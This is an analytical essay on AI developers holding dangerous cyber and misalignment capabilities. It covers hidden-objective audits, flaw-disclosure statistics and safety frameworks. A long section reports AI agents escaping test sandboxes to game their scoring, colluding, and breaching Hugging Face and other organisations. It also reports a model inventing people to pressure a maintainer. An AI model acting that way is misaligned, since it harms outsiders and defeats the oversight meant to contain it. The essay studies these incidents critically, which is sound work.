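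*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams examined a model with a secret aim that the researchers had planted. Three teams discovered the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't examine its parameters or training data, did not. This suggests that outside inspectors need more access than the ability to chat with a model. An ordinary model could not have shown this, because nobody would have known in advance that it had a hidden aim. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a blood test works has to try it on patients whose diagnosis she already has.

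A model with a planted aim may behave differently from one whose aim arose by accident, just as a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. Results from these models show what can happen and which methods can fail, but not how often ordinary training produces a deceptive model.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Researchers can often study misalignment in a model too weak to hurt anyone, whereas those who alter flu viruses need a dangerous virus to answer their question. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner and colleagues, reports that training a model with only half a billion parameters on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, made it behave in broadly misaligned ways. A model that small can give harmful advice, but it can't plan a break-in. Most of this research is easy to justify if researchers use the weakest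 model that will answer their question.

A stored model is also easier to contain than a virus. An infected technician can unknowingly carry a virus home, and it then spreads by itself, whereas a model on a disconnected computer does nothing until someone runs it. This advantage shrinks when researchers give a capable model tools and let it act, as Anthropic's researchers did when Mythos Preview got out of its test environment.

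AI models are harder to control than smallpox because they are easier to copy. A thief who wants smallpox has to reach one of two guarded freezers and keep the sample alive, but a model is a file, and someone can take a perfect copy while the original stays in place. The forgotten vials showed how difficult it is to be sure that every sample of a virus is gone, and it is even harder to be sure that every copy of a file is gone. Deleting a research version protects people only if nobody has copied it, so the best protection is to make few such versions of powerful models and to let outside testers use them on the developer's own computers.

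A small misaligned model is thus much easier to justify as necessary than an unsafeguarded copy of the developer's strongest model. The developer may still need that copy to learn what its strongest model can do, since testing a weaker one wouldn't show this. But it needs the copy only while the tests last. A developer that trained a Mythos-class model to hide its aims would be taking a risk much closer to Fouchier's.

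## How much harm the 2026 holdings have prevented

Even if no safer tool would do the job, a developer can justify holding a dangerous model only if doing so prevents enough harm to be worth the risk. For the cyber models of 2026, most of the evidence is counts of software flaws. It is fairly easy to tell from these counts how much work the models have created for engineers, but much harder to tell how many attacks that work has stopped.

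### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

When a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the people who maintain the software, who then have to release a fix. A hospital that uses the software is no safer until it installs that fix.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software it scans, last updated on 2 November. By then its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws, counted before anyone checks them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

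| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Share of those reviewed judged real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | no count | no count |

Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, copied the May figures for reports and fixes to a public mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so there is an independent record of them. Anthropic attributed the May candidates to Claude Mythos Preview, but the November totals also cover other Claude models, so they don't show how many of the 629 fixes depended on a restricted model.

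Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding. The other 1,862 went through the security firms, so more than 4,000 findings the firms had confirmed had not been sent that way. Some of these were already known, or were bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Many others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to report them.

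The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% by May to 12% by November, but the number without a known fix also grew, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some asked the company to slow down. The first reason no longer explains much, because more than five months have passed since then. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. Unannounced fixes and mistaken reports must account for some of the rest, but maintainers' lack of time probably accounts for a good deal of it.

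### Results from the partners

Anthropic keeps a separate count of the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own systems. It reported that in the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. It gave no figure for how many the partners had fixed.

The company also reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and that Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. It reported that Mozilla had found 271 flaws in Firefox, which is better evidence of protection because Mozilla had fixed them in a released version of the browser. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

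According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Anthropic said in October that Google had patched a group of Chrome flaws found by an unreleased Claude model and given them 62 public identifiers. The flaws included 13 ways to escape the sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer.

Customers of Claude Security also patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. By May, open-source maintainers had fixed far fewer flaws from Anthropic's reports. Anthropic explains that these customers were mostly companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that paying more people to make repairs might protect users sooner than giving more people access to Mythos.

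### Results from OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, and Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer there, publicly vouched for the model's help. His support matters because Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several earlier AI models, including Mythos Preview, and those searches had missed serious flaws.

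The same researchers developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes them as 948 "potential issues" for which OpenAI was preparing patches, so the figure is not a count of repairs.

Fernholz also reports that Max Justicz, a technology executive who looks for flaws as a hobby, joined the lower tier of OpenAI's programme by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a flaw and asked for others as bad or worse. Two hours later it had found one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The maintainers fixed it, and nobody is known to have exploited it. Wider access helped in this case, since no large partner had reported the flaw first, but a criminal with a convincing fake licence could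 have made the same request.

### Disputes over the figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has done much of the outside checking of Anthropic's numbers. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits if customers distrust raw counts of flaws. Garrity's figures are still worth considering because he takes most of them from Anthropic's own records.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers know how people use their software, though they may also have some reason to play down its flaws. In May, firms hired by Anthropic found a similar problem when they reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating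 for 62.4%. At that rate, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the candidates it had by then to prove serious. The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws therefore still holds, but if the partners also relied on the model's ratings, their count of 10,000 should be reduced by a similar proportion.

People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg of cURL analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, and judged only one invalid. It also quotes Anton Arapov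 of OpenSSL, who thought the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

These results can all be accurate, because Anthropic's 94.2% includes bugs that turn out to be known already and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach them. The rate therefore measures how often the models find real bugs, and overstates how often they find bugs worth fixing.

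Anthropic publishes two counts of fixed flaws, and they differ. One is its headline figure, and the other comes from a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. In September the headline figure was 421, while the ledger had 202 fixed flaws. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the headline figure was 629 and the ledger had 217. The number of fixes therefore rose by either 208 or 15 in about two months, depending on the count used.

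Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, and may list it only as reported until then. The ledger's figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But the company's definitions don't explain the difference between the two totals, and outsiders can't check a fix without knowing which software it was in.

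The ledger had about 1,650 duplicates in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as repeats of the company's own findings, so they show that Anthropic had overcounted, and it lowered three of its totals that month as a result. VulnCheck's reading of the duplicates is therefore less convincing. Garrity took them to show that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back without reporting them. Better evidence for this worry is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

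The security expert Bruce Schneier objected more broadly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026). He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that it was a big problem for Anthropic to withhold the details and ask for trust. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The ledger partly addresses his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report, so that anyone can later check that the company hasn't altered the report. A hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's complaint still applies to every finding Anthropic hasn't yet revealed.

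### Why a fix is not the same as an attack prevented

A fix prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw, and attackers ignore most flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found evidence that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. If the same share applied to Anthropic's 629 open-source fixes, about eight would have closed a flaw that attackers were going to use.

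That estimate is very rough. The 1.3% comes from a period when few criminals had models as good as Mythos Preview, and they may exploit a larger share once they have such models. The flaws also differ greatly in importance. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing that flaw could prevent more harm than fixing hundreds of ordinary ones.

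An attacker who can't use one flaw may use another or steal a password. For this reason, Anthropic now argues that hunting for individual flaws scales poorly, and that removing code from attackers' reach also protects against unknown flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives an example from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. After Anthropic's report, the maintainers put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. Such a change barely affects a count of fixes, but it may do more good than many individual fixes.

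In the most specific case of harm prevented, Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This case had nothing to do with software flaws. The bank may well have needed AI to spot the fraud, but it is hard to see why it needed a model that can write exploits.

### When discovery runs ahead of repair

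Searching for flaws can also make people less safe for a time. After a search, a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about is described in Anthropic's files, and perhaps also in a security firm's files and a volunteer's inbox. A thief who copied a list of several thousand unfixed flaws wouldn't need a model to find them.

Releasing a fix shows attackers where to look, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed it. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks".

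The number of updates has grown sharply. *Patch Tuesday March 2026* (Bicer, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release fixed 78 flaws in March, and *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) reports 570 in July. Bicer's company sells patching software, but Microsoft publishes its own fixes, so the totals are easy to check. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software organisations in June, and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Epoch AI thinks better tools caused some of the rise, but it also thinks more people may have been looking for flaws.

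Defenders still have to search for flaws, but a developer can start where someone is ready to fix them, and can report the worst ones before looking for more.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner partly follows this approach. Maintainers choose whether to join and can pause the reports, and Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with serious flaws. Unchecked findings also have no compulsory 90-day deadline. But the scanner speeds up reporting by skipping human review, so volunteers now have to do the checking that Anthropic couldn't keep up with. In an overstretched project, that extra work could delay fixing a serious flaw.

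### Attacks since April 2026

Records of real attacks so far show neither the surge the companies warned about nor a fall they could take credit for. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

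*H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), from the security firm Recorded Future, similarly found that most criminals who used AI in the first half of 2026 were improving familiar methods, and that few attacks ran without human direction.

Half of this period was before Project Glasswing began. The figures also count exploited flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that let criminals into one clinic counts as much as one that let them into a thousand.

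By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws it had traced to Anthropic. Garrity sees this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, if users installed the fixes before attackers could act. One of the two was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform for websites, and VulnCheck saw attackers try it on vulnerable machines it runs as decoys. Garrity doesn't establish whether the attackers learned of the flaw from its publication or would have found it anyway.

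The main benefit that Anthropic and OpenAI promise should appear only after attackers get models as good as the restricted ones. Researchers could then compare the projects Anthropic scanned with similar projects it didn't, to see whether attackers exploit fewer flaws in the scanned projects. They would need a full list of the scanned projects, but Anthropic names a project in its ledger only after the disclosure period for one of the project's flaws has ended.

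## How much harm dangerous holdings have done to outsiders

Attacks prevented by a patch are hard to count because they leave no trace. Harm is easier to count because somebody has usually lost something, although several victims in 2026 didn't know they had until an AI developer told them.

A capability held for defence can hurt outsiders in three ways. It can get out through theft or poor containment. An employee or approved user can misuse it. And an AI system can attack people without being told to. The worst cases of theft and misuse come from older holdings in espionage and biology, while almost all the known harm from AI holdings comes from systems that went beyond what anyone had authorised.

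### Theft and leaks

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to spy on foreign targets. In *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (2017), Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret, but the tool was producing a great deal of intelligence. When the agency learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

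On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea. In *WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the health service trusts in England. It estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further for treatment. Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no rise in deaths at the infected hospitals, though deaths are a crude measure of the harm from cancelled appointments.

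In June Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion (Greenberg 2018, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, Wired). EternalBlue can't account for all of that damage, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords.

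The NSA launched neither attack, and Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck. But because the agency had kept the flaw secret, hospitals had only those two months to install a patch they could have had years earlier. An AI developer that reports flaws promptly is in a better position than the NSA was. Its nearest equivalent to EternalBlue is its list of flaws it hasn't yet reported.

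Pathogens held in a laboratory can escape without being stolen. In August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease. She died in September. She worked above a laboratory where Henry Bedson was studying smallpox and related viruses, partly to learn whether an animal virus could take the place of smallpox after eradication. An official inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter concluded in 1980 that the virus came from that laboratory, though people still dispute how it reached her. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Her father died while in quarantine, apparently of a heart attack, and Bedson killed himself.

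Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and vaccinating hundreds of people. They could do this because doctors knew the disease and already had a good vaccine. Officials facing a leak of a newly engineered pathogen might have neither advantage.

Stolen access to a restricted AI model has so far done much less harm. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through an outside vendor's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, so this was partly insider misuse. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

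Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's environment (The Next Web). The company also said it had revoked the access, according to a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC (2026).

No outsider is known to have lost anything. The group used the model in place, and there is no sign that anyone copied its parameters, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. An anonymous source said the group had used the model harmlessly, and supported this account by showing a reporter screenshots and a live demonstration. People planning an attack would have had good reason to keep their access secret.

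### Insiders and approved users

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 others had to consider taking antibiotics for weeks because they might have breathed in spores.

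The US Justice Department concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence that no court tested.

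If the Justice Department is right, a programme meant to protect people from anthrax supplied the spores and the skill to use them. Ivins had decades of experience and permission to handle the bacteria. A background check can establish who an applicant is and what he has done, but he may hide his intentions or change later.

No vetted user of a restricted cyber model is publicly known to have attacked anyone with it. Such an attack could be hard to spot, because a security tester who breaks into a client's network behaves much like a criminal breaking into a stranger's. The developer can record every request to a hosted model, an advantage Fort Detrick lacked. These records help only if somebody examines them in time and can check whether the user had the network owner's permission.

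### AI systems that acted on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could write exploits. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks with tools, in an environment it meant to seal off from the internet. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

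Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked, because many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined even though they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

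The agents took login credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

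Other outsiders were involved too. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that agents used during the attack. The agents used two to relay or store data and two only to read. The passwords to these accounts were already exposed online, but that didn't mean the account holders had agreed to let anyone use them.

Hugging Face also had trouble defending itself against OpenAI's agents, which were running with reduced safeguards. When its engineers asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because a record of an attack looks much like a plan for one. The engineers used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack.

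Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm. The student Robert Morris released that program in 1988 as an experiment, and it disabled thousands of computers. One difference is that Morris released it deliberately, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. That difference matters much more to whether OpenAI committed a crime than to whether it owes its victims something.

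The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left them connected.

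One organisation lost credentials, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 computers, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's online application. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

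The models each responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped, although Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic regards all three breaches as failures of the test set-up more than of the models' values. This may be right, but the harm to the companies whose data the models took is the same either way.

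AISI, the British testing institute, also had a failure that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

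OpenAI apologised to Australia in September after its agents got into four government websites, according to *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where an agent opened non-public files. Nobody found patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

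The agents in the Indian cases did read personal and confidential records on organisations' live systems. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced this on 15 October, after several developers had told it. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the organisations had noticed. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that an unnamed official identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that most of the affected organisations were IT and financial companies. CERT-In didn't name the organisations publicly, so someone whose records an agent read may never find out.

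### Harm from tests for danger

The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches, the AISI incident and the Indian cases all happened during research or testing. As far as is known, developers and testers trying to measure what these models could do have harmed more outsiders than approved customers have.

The testers had good reasons for the conditions that made this possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They set difficult tasks, sometimes impossible ones by mistake, and ran them many times. AISI also left internet access open so that agents could download tools. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

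A developer that keeps a powerful model private must still test it, so some of the risk reaches people outside the company. Moving the tests to a public body wouldn't remove that risk, since AISI is a public body and its tests carry it too. Not testing would be worse, because nobody would know what safeguards the model needed.

But the way testers work must be necessary, as well as the testing itself. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for it. A tester who could measure the same ability on a disconnected network has no good reason to put outsiders at risk.

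### How well the holders responded

People who defend holding dangerous capabilities can reply that the damage has been modest. No restricted AI model is known to have caused a death, an injury, or the failure of a hospital or power grid. The official who spoke to The Indian Express said the damage in India was relatively limited because the developers had found and reported the intrusions in time.

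Deliberate attacks by criminals have reached many more victims. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a September campaign that used AI to compromise at least 395 organisations in 48 countries through flaws in print-management software. CERT-In also found criminals attacking Indian companies with AI tools that anyone can get, so deleting Mythos 5 wouldn't have prevented those attacks.

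Defenders can add that the holders behaved responsibly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI let outside investigators question its staff and examine more than a thousand records of agents' work. It also told the vendor about the software flaws its agents had exploited, and locked away the research model. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it saw the first signs of trouble and said it would monitor test records continuously. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its alert and is building controls that can block an agent during a test. Some developers also announced pauses in training in response.

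The reply is weaker on how the incidents came to light. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure, three months after the earliest breach. No affected organisation in India or in Anthropic's cases is known to have detected the intrusion on its own. *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that governments therefore depend on the companies that cause such breaches to report them voluntarily. The known cases are those that somebody chose to look for and disclose, so the true number is probably higher.

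Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also received warnings and failed to act on several of them. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in ways the company had forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a cyber test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by a new route the next day.

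OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Its new controls may well be better, but they don't excuse its decision to resume testing when it did. A holder that claims credit for learning from an incident should expect people to ask why it didn't see the problem beforehand.

### What a short record can say about catastrophes

Opponents of holding dangerous capabilities worry most about a rare disaster, such as criminals copying a model and using it to disable hospitals across a country. By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each offered restricted cyber models for about eight months without such a disaster.

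Eight months without such a disaster at either company is weak evidence of safety. Suppose each company had a 1% chance per year of causing one. The chance that both would get through eight months without one is about 99%. If the risk were 10% per year, that chance would still be about 87%, so eight quiet months barely help distinguish between the two levels of risk. Ruling out a risk above 1% per year with 95% confidence would take about 300 company-years without a disaster, or a decade for 30 companies.

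Even that calculation holds only if the risk stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so a good record with Mythos Preview is weak evidence of how safe a more capable successor will be, though better safeguards could make it safer.

The average harm so far can be a poor guide to future harm when one event can cause more damage than all earlier events combined. At the end of 2016, the NSA had held EternalBlue for about five years, and there were no known victims outside the agency's targets. Six months later, there were victims in some 150 countries.

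Smaller incidents are more informative, because they can be observed without estimating a tiny probability, and a disaster would probably require some of the same failures. The incidents of 2026 showed that capable agents can get past their developers' controls, that testers can be wrong about whether an agent has internet access, and that an organisation may not notice an intrusion for months.

It is hard to estimate how often such incidents happen. Anthropic found six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Test conditions, such as the open internet access and faulty task instructions in AISI's tests, explain the difference at least as much as the models do. Neither figure measures how likely a model in ordinary restricted use is to attack someone.

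The incidents also do not show how likely a loss of control is to become a disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about a test and had little reason to destroy anything. Agents with the same skills and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage with the same access. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal judgement, no easier to verify than the opposite view that developers will catch the next failure sooner because of this one.

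A developer that estimates its yearly risk of a catastrophic leak at 1% can't support that estimate just by noting that none has happened so far. It needs other evidence, such as published results from outsiders hired to try to steal the model.

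## Whether developers keep to the limits they set themselves

A developer that can't yet prove its risk is low can still promise to limit what it does. Many people who defend holding dangerous capabilities do so only on conditions such as strong security, limited use, outside checks and a readiness to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written and published a safety framework, a policy that matches dangerous capabilities with the precautions the company will take. Each company can change its own framework.

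### What triggers the limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) covers four kinds of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) uses two levels of danger, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines briefly.

| Threshold | Trigger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | Filters on requests, vetting of exempt users, security against theft |
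| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" they require | The same protections for a wider range of uses |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | AI with access to sensitive assets that could plausibly "carry out sabotage" and make a global catastrophe much likelier | Public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
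| Anthropic, automated research | AI that could replace all the company's researchers, or "double the rate of progress" plausibly due to AI | Stronger security, full logs of AI development, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

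Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, the ability that made Claude Mythos Preview dangerous, so no threshold required it to withhold that model. OpenAI does track hacking, and a model reaches its Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a number for how safe is safe enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

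### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained what the company called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The February rewrite divided the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. In April it added that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to, whereas the earlier commitment had obliged it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

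Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By his account, then, the company began withholding its most dangerous model in the same month that it dropped the pledge. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic did keep the model from the public even though the new policy didn't require it to.

The rewrite can also be defended as honest. If Anthropic no longer believed that it would stop while its rivals carried on, keeping the pledge in place would have misled anyone who relied on it. But people make such promises in advance because they know that keeping them may look unwise when the time comes, even if it is still the right choice.

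Anthropic had revised smaller promises before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, its next level of precautions, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing everything it had promised about ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

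In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one. This reasoning is less convincing for a model that is good at hacking, because many criminals could use a single stolen copy.

### A threshold met in November

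In a filing for its share sale on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the new policy's threshold for automated research. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company also disclosed in the filing that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration in research only after it occurred, and that it might rewrite the policy.

Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

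On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

Anthropic interpreted an unclear rule cautiously by declaring the threshold met before any model had clearly crossed it. But if METR's suspicion is right, the declaration came nearly four months late. Precautions tied to a threshold start only when the developer recognises that it has reached the threshold.

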